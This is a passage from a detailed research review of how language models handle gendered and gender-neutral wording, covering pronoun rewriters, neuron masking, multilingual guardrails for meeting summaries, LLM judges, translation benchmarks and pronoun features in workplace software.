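Both groups report word error rate, which is the number of words you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the correct answer, divided by the number of words in the correct answer. Most words in a sentence have nothing to do with gender, so a program that changed nothing would score fairly well. The table includes that baseline. All rates are percentages, and lower is better.

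| Test set | Sentences | No change | Rules | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: Twitter, Reddit, news, film quotes, jokes | 500 | 12.40 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues: WinoBias+ (artificial sentences) | 3,167 | 8.76 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues: film and TV subtitles | 500 | 14.09 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues: Reddit | 500 | 11.02 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

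Leaving the sentences unchanged gives an error rate of 12.4%, which makes a rate below 1% less impressive. Sun and colleagues' rules still eliminated about 95% of the baseline errors, and their network eliminated about 92%.

Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained a network on two million examples produced by rules, and the network outperformed those rules. On the Reddit test, the rules made 43 errors and the network made 6, all of them involving spaces or unfamiliar characters. The rules occasionally made mistakes, such as turning "He's worked" into "They are worked", but most of the training examples were right, and the network learned the general pattern.

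Sun and colleagues' network also handled some grammar better than their rules. For "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark", the rules produced "They sing" but left "dances" unchanged, while the network corrected both verbs. The network lost its advantage on spaces, emoji and symbols, which caused nearly half of its mistakes, such as "theirjob". Sun and colleagues had trained it on tidy Wikipedia sentences and tested it partly on tweets and Reddit comments, whereas Vanmassenhove and colleagues used Reddit for training and for one of their tests. Vanmassenhove and colleagues attribute their better scores to better rules, but they could not obtain Sun and colleagues' test set, so nobody has compared the two programs on the same sentences.

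Both of Sun and colleagues' rewriters made more mistakes on feminine sentences than on masculine ones. One reason is that "her" is harder to rewrite than "him", because it can become either "them" or "their". Another is that about 70% of the gendered Wikipedia sentences were masculine.

### Why a rewriter cannot correct misgendering

These programs receive only a sentence, so they cannot determine whether a pronoun was right. In effect, they apply a neutral fallback to everyone. They would neutralize Robin's "he" and the engineer's "his", but also a correct "she" for Carla.

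The outcome therefore depends on the person's pronouns, not on whether the original text was wrong. Robin, who uses "they", always ends up with the right pronoun. If a model calls a trans man "she" in one sentence and, correctly, "he" in the next, the rewriter changes both to "they", which removes the misgendering in the first sentence but degenders him in the second. For someone who uses "xe", the rewriter replaces a wrong "he" with "they", which is also wrong.

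The low error rates do not measure any of this. The correct answer in every test was the neutral sentence, so a program that degendered everyone perfectly would have an error rate of 0%.

Vanmassenhove and colleagues note that their program works one sentence at a time and cannot rewrite a particular person's pronouns, a feature they hoped to add later. Sun and colleagues wanted to help people choose their own pronouns and called inferring those pronouns an "anti-goal". Rewriting only the engineer's pronoun would again require coreference resolution and a profile or source text.

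Rewriting can also reverse the meaning of a sentence about pronouns. Both sets of rules always replace "he" with "they", so "Robin asked colleagues not to use 'he'" would become "Robin asked colleagues not to use 'they'".

### One person or a group

Even when "they" is the right pronoun, it can make a sentence harder to understand. In "Robin told the auditors that he would send his figures on Monday", the pronoun is wrong for Robin, but it is clear who will send the figures. The rewritten sentence, "Robin told the auditors that they would send their figures on Monday", could mean that the auditors will send them. Sun and colleagues' filter would accept the original sentence, because it checks only for gendered pronouns and "the auditors" is not one. The rewritten sentence would also have a word error rate of zero.

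Hartmann's comparison of people and models on Reddit comments gives some idea of how well readers handle this. Hartmann excluded people who did badly on the attention checks and kept the better half of the rest, whose mean accuracy was still only 78.5%, well below Kimi K3's score.

That figure overstates how confusing "they" usually is. The test had about equal numbers of plural, unspecified and specific uses, while in ordinary Reddit comments the plural is by far the most common. Adjusting for this, Hartmann estimated that the same people would be right 92.3% of the time, and that Kimi K3, which made no mistakes on plurals, would be right 98.6% of the time. People had little trouble with "they" for one specific person. Participants made most of their mistakes on the unspecified use, partly because the instructions classified words like "everyone" as plural and many participants disagreed.

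Rewritten text is likely to be harder than these comments, partly because the test left out ambiguous cases. The commenters also chose "they" themselves, so they could word the rest of the sentence to make the meaning clear. A rewriter puts "they" into sentences that were worded with "he" or "she" in mind and may be unclear without it.

Sometimes only the wider context shows whether "them" is singular or plural. One commenter complained of seeing "them" post on social media without replying to "their personal email". The comment doesn't show whether this was one person or several, but an earlier one by the same user mentioned "an artist". Hartmann warns that a model asked whom "them" refers to might guess a band or an agency. Earlier research cited in the study found that models asked to resolve a pronoun tend to answer without checking whether the text is ambiguous. A second model used to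 extract tasks from the rewritten meeting summary could assign Robin's task to the auditors without anyone noticing.

### Changing the model's internal activity

A more recent approach is to influence the wording as the model generates it. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looked for neurons tied to masculine, feminine or neutral wording and switched some of them off. A neuron is a small unit in the network that produces a number, its activation, for each piece of text it processes.

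The researchers tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They ran masculine, feminine and neutral sentences through each model and recorded which neurons responded. For each neuron, they measured how much stronger its average activation was for one kind of sentence than for the other two, and how much more often its activation was positive. They assigned a neuron to a category only if its activations clearly set that category apart from the other two. The early layers contained most of the neurons they found in Qwen and the largest share of those in Llama.

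They then asked the models to rewrite sentences in masculine, feminine or neutral form. For a neutral rewrite, they used a mask to switch off the masculine and feminine neurons while keeping the neutral ones. The model received the same written instruction with and without the mask, so the experiment measured what masking added to the instruction. The researchers counted words from lists of masculine, feminine and neutral terms, and considered masking successful if the share of target words stayed the same or rose while both other shares fell.

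For neutral rewrites, masking met this test in only one of four settings, Qwen on the larger dataset (InclusiveGender). The table gives each kind of word as a percentage of all generated words, first without and then with the mask.

| Model and dataset | Neutral words | Masculine words | Feminine words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, InclusiveGender | 14.19 → 14.42 | 0.95 → 0.92 | 0.23 → 0.22 |
| Qwen, GCGender | 6.43 → 6.42 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.09 → 0.06 |
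| Llama, InclusiveGender | 22.44 → 22.13 | 0.43 → 0.41 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Llama, GCGender | 10.12 → 10.13 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.06 → 0.06 |

The changes are tiny, mainly because the instruction had already removed nearly all the gendered words. A developer who wants neutral text from these models would gain almost nothing by adding the mask.

Masking had larger effects on gendered rewrites. With Llama on InclusiveGender, feminine words rose from 7.55% to 8.44% when the target was feminine. But some of the reported successes are doubtful. For masculine rewrites by Llama on the same dataset, the main results list a fall of 0.65 percentage points in feminine words, while the appendix shows a rise from 0.89% to 1.54%. The results for Qwen on GCGender have a similar discrepancy, and both cases would count as failures under the researchers' own test if the appendix is correct.

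Human ratings were more favourable. Two annotators judged 200 outputs without knowing which method had produced them. With the instruction alone, they rated 85.4% and 86.9% of outputs as expressing only the target gender, and masking raised these figures to 99.0% and 94.4%. They disagreed about the effect on meaning. With masking, the share of outputs that preserved the main idea rose from 98.0% to 100% in one annotator's ratings but fell from 93.4% to 85.9% in the other's. The ratings combine all three target genders, so they don't show how well masking worked for neutral text.

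The published examples give some support to the second annotator. In the neutral rewrite of a sentence about a fireman who carried a child to safety, masking produced the ungrammatical "rescued the child escape". In another example, "The chairwoman announced her decision" became "The man communicated his decision", which omits the person's role.

Like the 2021 rewriters, masking does not target one person. In the feminine version of the fireman sentence, masking produced "The woman firefighter rescued the girl and carried her out of danger". The original called the child "him", so the child's gender changed along with the firefighter's. The instruction alone also changed "him" to "her", so it does not target one person either. A mask that favoured neutral wording for the supplier's engineer would also apply to Carla.

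### Stereotypes and correct gender in the same neurons

A model with a neutral default should not infer that a nurse is a woman, but it should still use "she" for Carla when the attendance list gives that pronoun. Switching off neurons to prevent the inference can also damage the model's ability to use the listed pronoun. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) examined whether the two kinds of prediction can be separated inside a model.

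Their benchmark, also called GKnow, has stereotypical prompts, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't", and factual ones, such as "The woman is nice, isn't". The expected next word is "she" in both cases, but only "woman" is female by definition. The researchers used 6,992 of the benchmark's 91,490 prompts to study two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 7B.

They first looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connections in a model that could reproduce at least 80% of its performance on one type of prompt. They then tested each circuit on the other types. In Llama, the circuit for inferring gender from stereotypical words like "nurse" fully reproduced the model's performance at inferring gender from a pronoun, as in "She identifies as". The model appears to use many of the same connections for both tasks.

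Next, the researchers identified the neurons that contributed most to stereotypical predictions and set their activation to zero. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that Llama assigned to the expected word, the word for the opposite gender and a neutral word ("they" or "person").

| Prompts | Expected word | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical, intact model | 67.7 | 28.9 | 3.4 |
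| Stereotypical, 50 neurons off | 47.0 | 23.8 | 29.2 |
| Factual, intact model | 91.5 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Factual, 50 neurons off | 79.9 | 12.4 | 7.8 |

On stereotypical prompts, the effect was close to what a neutral default is meant to achieve. Both gendered words became less likely, and "they" or "person" became much more likely. On factual prompts, where the text states the gender, nearly half of the probability lost by the expected word went to the opposite gender. In the intact model, the expected word was the most likely of the three options in every factual prompt. With 50 neurons off, the word for the opposite gender was most likely in 5.5% of these prompts, contradicting the text, and the neutral word was most likely in another 5%.

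Veloso and Schütze describe stereotypes and factual gender as "severely entangled", but the overlap is not complete. The expected word lost about 30% of its probability on stereotypical prompts and about 13% on factual ones. Their definition of factual gender also includes names, so a model scores worse if it gives "she" a lower probability for Mary. Under a neutral default, that lower probability would be an improvement, because a name is weak evidence of someone's pronouns.

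The results do not directly contradict those of You and colleagues, who chose neurons differently and selected only those that clearly preferred one category. But You and colleagues measured whether a whole sentence took on the requested gender, not whether the model could still use the right pronoun for someone whose gender the text had given. Veloso and Schütze found that tests can easily miss the loss of this ability. On a benchmark that measures only stereotypes, a model scores better when it becomes less likely to produce the expected word, even if it also becomes more likely to call a woman "he".

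## Written instructions for meeting summaries in 42 languages

A developer can also put an instruction in the prompt instead of masking neurons. In You and colleagues' experiment, the instruction removed so many gendered words that few were left for masking to remove. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* tests instructions in 42 languages and dialects, including English. Sunayana Sitaram and four colleagues at Microsoft wrote a guardrail for each language and added it to a prompt for summarising meetings. According to native speakers, the share of summaries that assumed someone's gender fell from 70% to 24%, and the share that got someone's gender wrong fell from 26% to 14%.

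The drop in assumptions is probably real, but the prompt used for comparison makes it look larger than it would be in ordinary use. The drop in mistakes is an average, and the results differ greatly between languages.

### Drafting the guardrails with native speakers

Sitaram and colleagues began with Microsoft's style guides, which give advice on inclusive writing in each language. An outside agency recruited ten native speakers per language, who rated their agreement with the guide from 1 to 5 and commented on how to handle gender neutrality in their language. The researchers then revised the instructions based on the comments.

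The average rating was 4.2, compared with 4.7 for English. The table gives some of the ratings and comments.

| Language | Rating | Comments from speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 4.8 | Neutral wording is simple |
| Spanish | 4.7 | Neutral wording can produce malformed sentences |
| Russian | 4.5 | Plural pronouns for one person sound very unnatural |
| Ukrainian | 4.5 | Writers increasingly prefer generic terms to masculine ones |
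| Croatian | 3.9 | Neutral wording can produce malformed sentences |
| German (Switzerland) | 3.8 | Speakers disagree about the gender asterisk |
| German (Germany) | 3.7 | Speakers disagree about the gender asterisk |
| Hebrew | 3.4 | Dots or dashes inside words are unacceptable and hard to read |

Some comments were as much about politics as about grammar. One Croatian speaker compared the task to installing "a jet engine onto a Harley-Davidson" and predicted that even a perfect solution would make people angry.

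About three quarters of the 420 participants had linguistics training. Only 2%, or about eight people, identified as nonbinary, so most languages had no nonbinary adviser. The participants were well placed to judge what sounds natural in their language, but less able to say which words a nonbinary person would want. Hossain and colleagues had asked gender-diverse people about this directly.

### Languages without a simple equivalent of "they"

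How much a guardrail has to do depends on the language. Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian, Turkish and Indonesian are largely gender-neutral, especially in their pronouns. Japanese speakers tend to use nouns where English speakers would use pronouns, and Korean speakers rarely use "he" or "she" in everyday speech.

In German, repeating the noun instead of using a pronoun still gives a gender, because the supplier's engineer is either an *Ingenieur* or an *Ingenieurin*. The ordinary word for "they", *sie*, also means "she", and with a plural verb it suggests a group. Some nonbinary people use neopronouns such as *xier*, but German has no agreed equivalent of singular "they".

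Russian marks gender on past-tense verbs. "Said" is *skazal* for a man and *skazala* for a woman, so even "Sasha said" requires a choice. A summary could use the present tense instead, but the model would have to do this for every verb about Sasha.

Speakers of several languages also reported that people commonly use the masculine plural as a neutral form. Others think neutral language should replace this usage. Two native speakers could therefore disagree about whether a sentence is neutral, even if they agree about its grammar.

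Professional translators rarely choose the same gender-neutral wording. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, had three translators per language write neutral versions of the same 200 sentences. Their versions were identical for 9.3% of the sentences in German, 11% in Spanish and 14.9% in Greek. For "pensioners", the German translators used three different phrases to avoid the masculine *Rentner*, including *Menschen in Rente* (people in retirement). Word error rate, which researchers used to score English rewriters, would work badly here because it would penalise good neutral sentences that differ from the reference.

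### The German guardrail and the gender asterisk

The revised German guardrail contains these instructions, among others:

- Replace masculine and feminine nouns with neutral ones, such as words ending in *-kraft* or *-personal*, or with general terms such as *Eltern* (parents).
- Avoid inventing words that sound unnatural.
- If there is no other neutral option, use a gender asterisk, as in *Kolleg\*innen* (colleagues), but do this sparingly and only if the user has already used one.
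- When writing about people in general, use plural nouns instead of "he" or "she".
- Use an article instead of a possessive pronoun, for example "the document" instead of "his document" or "her document".

Much of this reads like advice for software manuals. One example is about users who have the right permissions, and one instruction suggests addressing the reader as *Sie*, the formal "you". The guardrail allows pronouns for real people, but most of its advice is about generic references, while a meeting summary is mostly about particular people.

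Some of the advice would still help with the engineer. The model could write "because the team is short of staff" and leave out "his". It could also call the engineer a *Fachkraft* (skilled worker), but that noun is grammatically feminine, so a later pronoun would be *sie*. A reader might take this to mean that the engineer is a woman.

The asterisk caused the most disagreement among German speakers. It separates the stem of a noun from its feminine ending to show that the word includes people of every gender. The original style guide recommended it. Some participants agreed, while others objected that the main authority on German spelling had not accepted it.

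That authority is the Council for German Orthography (Rat für deutsche Rechtschreibung), whose rules bind schools and public administration in the German-speaking countries. Its statement *Geschlechtergerechte Schreibung* (2023) supports gender-fair language but does not recommend adding the asterisk to the official rules. Under its criteria, gender-fair texts should be easy to understand and read aloud, legally unambiguous, and as easy as possible to translate automatically. The council then announced revised rules (Rat für deutsche Rechtschreibung, 2024), which state that signs such as the asterisk are not part of the core of German orthography, but it acknowledged that people use them.

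People disagree about what follows from this. In *Was der Rechtschreibrat beschlossen hat*, council member Lobin (2023) writes that some press reports of an earlier decision said the council had continued to ban gendered spellings, while others said it had half accepted them. Lobin explains that the council had classified the signs as special characters. Bavaria's education ministry (Bayerisches Staatsministerium für Unterricht und Kultus) told state schools that a rule change in April 2024 prohibited the signs in official correspondence. German-studies scholars at the Universität Gießen argue in a statement that the official rules do not justify marking the signs as errors.

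The dispute continued in 2026. *Deutsches Auswärtiges Amt verzichtet auf Genderschreibweise* (2026), on the Catholic news site kath.net, reported that Germany's Foreign Office was giving up gender spellings. Großmann and Oktar (2026) argue in *Episode 12. Kann Sprache gleichzeitig korrekt, barrierefrei und gendergerecht sein?* that gender-fair language is compatible with German spelling.

A fixed rule about the asterisk would therefore suit some organisations and break the rules of others. Following the user's own practice is a sensible compromise for a writing assistant, but it is harder to apply to meeting summaries. Some speakers pronounce the asterisk as a short pause before the feminine ending, and a transcript may not show the pause.

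### Twenty invented meetings

Sitaram and colleagues could not find suitable meeting transcripts in all these languages, so they had GPT-4o write them. They used the same 20 scenarios in every language, set in places such as hospitals, schools and offices. In one scenario, a man, a woman and a person whose gender "cannot readily be identified" discuss the launch of a soap brand. In another, from the first version of *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach*, two male doctors and a female doctor discuss administrative changes at their hospital.

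A second GPT-4o prompt checked each transcript against its scenario. If the transcript failed, the first prompt ran again with feedback from the second. After three or four rounds, native speakers corrected the results, paying special attention to anyone whose gender was supposed to be unclear. They could remove clues to that person's gender even if this lost some of the meaning.

GPT-4o then summarised every transcript with and without the guardrail. Three native speakers per language rated the summaries on three measures:

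- **Gender assumption** is 1 if the summary gives someone a gender when the context mentions none, and 0 otherwise.
- **Gender mistake** is 1 if the summary contradicts a person's specified gender, for example by using masculine pronouns for a woman or a nonbinary person, and 0 otherwise.
- **Quality** ranges from 0 to 2 and covers key points, identification of the participants, grammar and fluency, but not gender errors.

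The two gender measures apply to a whole summary, so a summary with one wrong pronoun counts the same as a summary with ten. Their percentages therefore cannot be compared with the sentence-level rates in *MISGENDERMENDER*.

The budget covered human ratings in only 27 of the 42 languages. These included Swiss Standard German but not Hebrew or the German used in Germany. Hebrew speakers rated the style guide only 3.4.

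### What the human raters found

| Measure | Without guardrail | With guardrail | Share of languages that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a gender assumption | 70% | 24% | 96% |
| Summaries with a gender mistake | 26% | 14% | 54% |
| Quality (0 to 2) | 1.7 | 1.8 | 65% |

The percentages in the last column correspond to 25, 14 and 17 out of 26 languages, probably the 27 without English. The guardrails clearly reduced assumptions nearly everywhere, with no sign that they made the summaries worse in other respects. But almost one summary in four still contained an assumption, so a developer would need to validate the output as well.

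Gender mistakes fell by nearly half on average but did not fall in 12 of the 26 languages. Some of those languages may have had few mistakes to begin with. Sitaram and colleagues report slight increases in languages including Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, but their chart shows a sharp increase in Russian. The abstract's claim that the guardrails reduced misgendering "across all languages" is therefore wrong for gender mistakes.

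Small changes in a single language mean little. Each language had only 20 transcripts, so one summary changes its rate by 5 percentage points, and GPT-4o's settings allowed its output to vary between runs. The sharp rise in Russian is less likely to be due to chance.

The speakers' ratings of the style guides did not predict these problems, since people can approve of a rule that a model then applies badly. Spanish, Russian and Ukrainian all had ratings of 4.5 or higher.

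The study does not establish why a guardrail would cause mistakes. The grammatical gender of neutral nouns may be one reason. The Spanish word *persona* is feminine even when it refers to a man, so adjectives that agree with it are feminine too. A model could wrongly carry the feminine forms over into the next sentence, or a rater could mark the correct feminine adjectives as gender mistakes.

### What the prompts asked for

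The published prompt for summaries without guardrails includes an instruction for GPT-4o to specify every participant's gender. A model can follow that instruction for the engineer only by guessing or by stating that the gender is unknown, so the 70% rate is a poor estimate of how often GPT-4o would assume a gender in an ordinary summary.

If that line remained in the prompt when the researchers added the guardrails, the experiment shows that a guardrail can largely override a request for gender, but not how much one would help when the prompt never mentions gender. A developer whose prompt contains such a line could also delete it.

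The researchers also did not compare their guardrail with a simpler one. A single sentence telling the model to avoid gendered words for anyone whose gender the transcript does not state might have worked just as well in many languages. They did not test the original style guides against the revised ones either. The results support having an instruction, but they cannot show how much consulting native speakers contributed.

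Sitaram and colleagues count degendering as misgendering, and they also count masculine pronouns for a nonbinary person as a gender mistake. But the instructions for the LLM judge, the GPT-4o prompt used to score the summaries, cover only male and female mistakes. A judge that followed them literally could ignore both "he" for Robin and "they" for Carla.

The human raters used the same measures, but it is unclear whether they were as narrow about what counted as a mistake. If they were, a guardrail that made the model call everyone "they" would do very well in the experiment. The fall in mistakes could then partly reflect degendering, because a summary with fewer gendered words has fewer that can be wrong.

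GPT-4o wrote the transcripts, checked them, summarised them and judged the summaries. The native speakers' corrections and ratings reduce the risk that its judgments favoured its own output. But all the results come from one version of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and newer models may follow the guardrails and the judging instructions better.

### Agreement between the judge and people

Sitaram and colleagues compared the judge's scores with the majority vote of the three human raters. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

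κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| Measure | Agreement among human raters | Agreement between judge and human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Gender assumption | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Gender mistake | about 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Quality | 0.63 | 0.03 |

The 0.80 is an estimate from the reported average of 0.75 across the three measures. It suggests that people did not find gender mistakes especially hard to recognise, so inconsistent human ratings are unlikely to be the main reason for the judge's low agreement on these mistakes.

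An invented example shows how low a kappa of 0.14 is. Suppose people find a gender mistake in 15 of 100 summaries and the judge also flags 15, but only four summaries are flagged by both. They agree on 78 summaries, the four that both flag and the 74 that neither flags. By chance they would agree on 74.5%, because 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745. Kappa is then (0.78 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.14. This judge would miss 11 of the 15 mistakes and raise 11 false alarms, so its precision and recall would both be about 27%.

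Other combinations of errors can produce the same kappa, but no checker with that kappa would be good. GPT-4's published results on the model-generated sentences in *MISGENDERMENDER* correspond to a kappa of about 0.34, and the model had a gender profile for each person in that test.

Agreement on assumptions was better. If the judge and the human raters each flagged half the summaries, a kappa of 0.42 would mean they agreed on 71% of them. That might be enough to compare two prompts over many summaries, but it is too low to decide whether to block or edit a single summary.

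The judge was unreliable on mistakes even for comparing prompts. The judge's ratings showed that the guardrails helped in Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, the four languages in which people found more mistakes with the guardrails than without them. A developer who relied on the judge would have released the Russian guardrail as an improvement.

The judge's errors also varied by language. In languages with little digital text, it reported too few assumptions without the guardrails and too many with them, which made the guardrails look less effective than they were. It was especially unreliable in Welsh, where it found far more misgendering than people did. Across all the languages, however, its reliability depended more on the measure than on the amount of text available.

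The researchers also asked the judge to compare pairs of summaries and choose the one with fewer gender errors. It chose the guardrail version more often in every language, both for assumptions and for mistakes. But the published prompt for comparing mistakes repeats the one for assumptions. If the researchers used that prompt, the result for mistakes provides no separate evidence about them. When the judge compared quality, its choice depended on the order of the summaries.

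LLM judges can do better on narrower tasks. Savoldi and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether translated sentences were gendered or neutral, and it matched human labels for 92% of 1,000 translations. Accuracy ranged from 89% for German and Greek to 96% for Spanish. They prompted the model to list every phrase that refers to people and label each as masculine, feminine or neutral before judging the sentence. They also told it to consider what a phrase conveys about people, not its grammatical gender, so the German word *Fachkraft* ("skilled worker"), which is grammatically feminine, would count as neutral.

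That judge did not have to match several people in a long transcript with their genders. It also treated neutral wording as always correct, so it could not detect degendering. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) includes another narrow task, identifying the gender of the main character in generated text. Two people had a kappa of 0.73 on 160 examples, and agreement was 0.60 with GPT-4o-mini as a third rater. Models seem better at recognising which gender a text expresses than at deciding whether that gender is correct.

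### Gender errors in translation

Companies that work in several languages may also translate their summaries, which can introduce more errors. *MiTTenS* (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set covering translation between English and 26 other languages. Its passages state the relevant person's gender, so a wrong pronoun in the translation is a gender mistake rather than an assumption.

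One group of passages reveals a person's gender late. The Spanish sentence "Vino de inmediato cuando se enteró porque es una buena bibliotecaria" means "She came right away when she found out because she is a good librarian." Only the last three words show that the librarian is a woman, but the English sentence needs "she" at the start. Another group is in languages such as Finnish, whose pronouns don't indicate gender, and uses nouns such as "mother" to show it.

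For translation into English, each source passage contains only one person whose gender matters, so a program can score the output by checking for wrong pronouns. This avoids the coreference errors that affected the word list in *MISGENDERMENDER*.

In tests from December 2023, GPT-4 was right 99.1% of the time and Mistral 7B, a small open model, was right 92.7% of the time. Their worst results for any combination of gender, language and type of passage were 66.7% and 14.3%. Some combinations may have had very few passages, since 14.3% could mean one correct answer out of seven. But every system did worse on passages that required "she" than on those that required "he", so a high average can hide errors that mostly affect women.

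*MiTTenS* does not cover nonbinary people. Robinson and colleagues called the errors it measures "misgendering" in earlier drafts. They changed the term to "gender mistranslation" after reviewers commented, because they agreed that "misgendering" is most meaningful for transgender and nonbinary people.

The test set from Savoldi and colleagues, mGeNTE, also covers cases where the model should avoid giving a gender. It has 1,500 English sentences from the European Parliament for each of four target languages (Italian, Spanish, German and Greek). Only half of the sentences state a gender. The researchers asked five open models to label each sentence as gendered or neutral and then translate it accordingly.

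The models were good at labelling, with average F1 scores from 0.83 to 0.94 depending on the model and language. They were much worse at writing the neutral translations, and often used masculine or feminine words to translate a sentence they had labelled as neutral. If a developer asks whether the engineer's gender is known, a model may therefore correctly answer no and still use gendered words for the engineer in the summary.

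The models produced neutral translations most often when the prompt both described their role as a specialist in gender-neutral language and gave guidelines for writing it, and least often when it did neither. The larger models generally gained more from the extra text. This independently supports the idea behind the Microsoft guardrails, although the models were inconsistent even with the full prompt. The guidelines ruled out newly invented word endings and paired masculine and feminine forms, leaving mainly synonyms, collective nouns and rephrasing.

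The researchers examined which parts of the prompt most influenced the largest model, Qwen 2.5 72B. Its labels depended mainly on the task description, while its translations depended more on the guidelines and the examples of neutral sentences. The "neutral" label it had written had about the same influence whether the translation turned out neutral or gendered. Developers writing a guardrail may therefore find examples of good neutral sentences more useful than an instruction to check for gender first.

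### Pronouns in workplace software

The published version of *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach* appeared in November 2025. The researchers released the guardrails, transcripts and ratings for others to use, but recommend testing the guardrails in each application first because they could increase misgendering. There appears to be no published evaluation of the guardrails in a working product.

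Microsoft's own software uses a related approach. A product roadmap from Microsoft (2025) lists July 2025 as the release date for a feature that lets Copilot, the company's AI assistant, use the pronouns in people's profiles. According to *Frequently asked questions about pronouns in Microsoft 365*, Copilot can use these pronouns in meeting recaps, and it uses a name or "they" for someone who has not listed any. This fallback is a neutral default in the stricter sense. The help page does not mention the guardrails or explain how the rule works in languages without an equivalent of "they".

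The feature also has some of the privacy problems of gender profiles. Everyone in the organisation, including people with guest accounts, can see a person's pronouns, and users can't hide them from particular colleagues. If someone changes their pronouns, Copilot does not correct the text it has already generated.

In *Pronouns still incorrect*, a post on Zoom's user forum, CharlieW (2025) complained that Zoom's AI Companion kept using "he" in meeting summaries although CharlieW's profile had listed "she" for months. A Zoom employee replied in December 2025 that AI Companion did not automatically apply saved pronouns to summaries, and suggested adding pronouns to the display name and editing the summaries before sharing them.

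## Summaries and rewrites that add a gender

A company's software has no saved pronouns for the supplier's engineer, but a checker can compare the summary with the transcript. Kotek and colleagues used this kind of comparison to test how GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the short texts in ProText. When the source used "he" or "she" for the main character, fewer than 5% of the rewrites misgendered that person. When the source used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she".

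### The 640 texts

One hundred native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States wrote the texts, which average 66 words. The researchers told each writer what kind of noun and which pronoun ("he", "she", "they" or none) to use for the main character. The writer then chose a noun from a list and could write about anything harmless. The researchers encouraged slang, sarcasm, emojis and unfinished sentences, so many of the texts resemble messages to a friend.

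The lists sort the nouns by the gender that people associate with them:

| Type of noun | Texts | Masculine example | Feminine example | Neutral example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 200 | Jack | Emma | Robin |
| Occupation | 180 | engineer | social worker | journalist |
| Title | 130 | Mr. | Mrs. | Dr. |
| Kinship term | 130 | husband | wife | spouse |

In 40 of the occupation texts, the pronoun goes against the stereotype. One is a message that refers to a firefighter as "she" throughout. None of the texts with names, titles or kinship terms do this, because the writers found combinations such as "mom" with "he" confusing. ProText therefore does not test how a model writes about someone named Elizabeth who uses "he", although such people are especially likely to be misgendered.

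The researchers judge each rewrite by the rule described earlier, which accepts neutral pronouns but not an added gendered pronoun or a change of gender. They apply the rule inconsistently when a rewrite changes "they" to "she". In one chart they count this as gendering, their term for a gender assumption, but in discussing an example they call it misgendering. The change is misgendering if the person uses "they" and a gender assumption if the writer just chose a neutral word, but it isn't possible to tell from the texts which applies.

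### What the two models changed

In April 2025, the researchers asked both models to rewrite every text twice, once in a journalistic style and once more humorously, which produced about 2,560 rewrites. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the pronouns for the main character, and people checked all of its labels. ProText is also meant for testing summaries, but the researchers didn't ask for any in these prompts.

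When the source had "he" or "she", the rate stayed below 5% in all three stereotype categories. The researchers describe added gender as "common" when the source had "they" or no pronoun, but give no overall percentage in the text. The additions followed stereotypes, with "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For neutral nouns such as "healthcare worker", the models chose "he" more often than "she". Similarly, both models tested in *ConGA* (2026), a machine translation study, mostly used masculine forms when the English gave no clue to a person's gender.

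One ProText source describes a social worker's visit to discuss making a grandmother's house more accessible, and it uses no pronoun for the social worker. In Gemini's humorous version, the social worker "graced us with her presence" and later became "the nice lady".

Errors were most frequent with titles and kinship terms and least frequent with occupations. Part of this difference may come from the rule, which allows pronouns that fit the source's gender cues but does not specify whether a word like "husband" is such a cue. If a source mentions "the husband" without a pronoun and the rewrite uses "he", the model has added a pronoun but hardly any information about gender. The chart of added gender probably includes these cases, since it covers every change from no pronoun to "he" or "she". Veloso and Schütze avoided this problem by keeping words like "woman" separate from words like "nurse",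 whereas ProText puts "husband" and "engineer" in the same stereotype category.

### Mrs. Thompson

Another source is a message about Mrs. Thompson, who has the plans ready for the next day. The writer uses "they" for Mrs. Thompson twice and also quotes someone called Jenny, who does the same. GPT-4o's journalistic version handled the three pronouns in three different ways:

| Source | Rewrite |
|---|---|
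| "They've been on top of everything" | "she has meticulously managed all details" |
| Jenny: "They've got it all locked down" | Unchanged |
| "they'll handle it" | "Mrs. Thompson is prepared to address them" |

GPT-4o reproduced "they" in the quotation, so the pronoun was available to it. Journalists are not supposed to alter quotations, which may be why the model copied Jenny's words but wrote the rest in its own. The writer and Jenny both used "they" for Mrs. Thompson, which is better evidence of Mrs. Thompson's pronouns than the title "Mrs." is, even though many people would expect "she" to follow that title.

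Someone who reads "she" in one sentence and "they" in the next could also easily conclude that Jenny was talking about a whole team. A checker that only looked for "they" somewhere in the rewrite would pass this text, so it has to check each mention separately.

### Writers, spouses and groups

Kotek and colleagues found further problems in 2.2% of the data, or about 56 cases if the percentage refers to all the rewrites. They left these out of the main rates.

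Some rewrites add a gender to the person who wrote the source. When a model turns a first-person message into a news report, it has to refer to the writer in the third person. In one case, a person who had strayed into a national park while hunting became "a local hunter" who "found himself" in a confrontation with a warden, although the source did not give the writer's gender.

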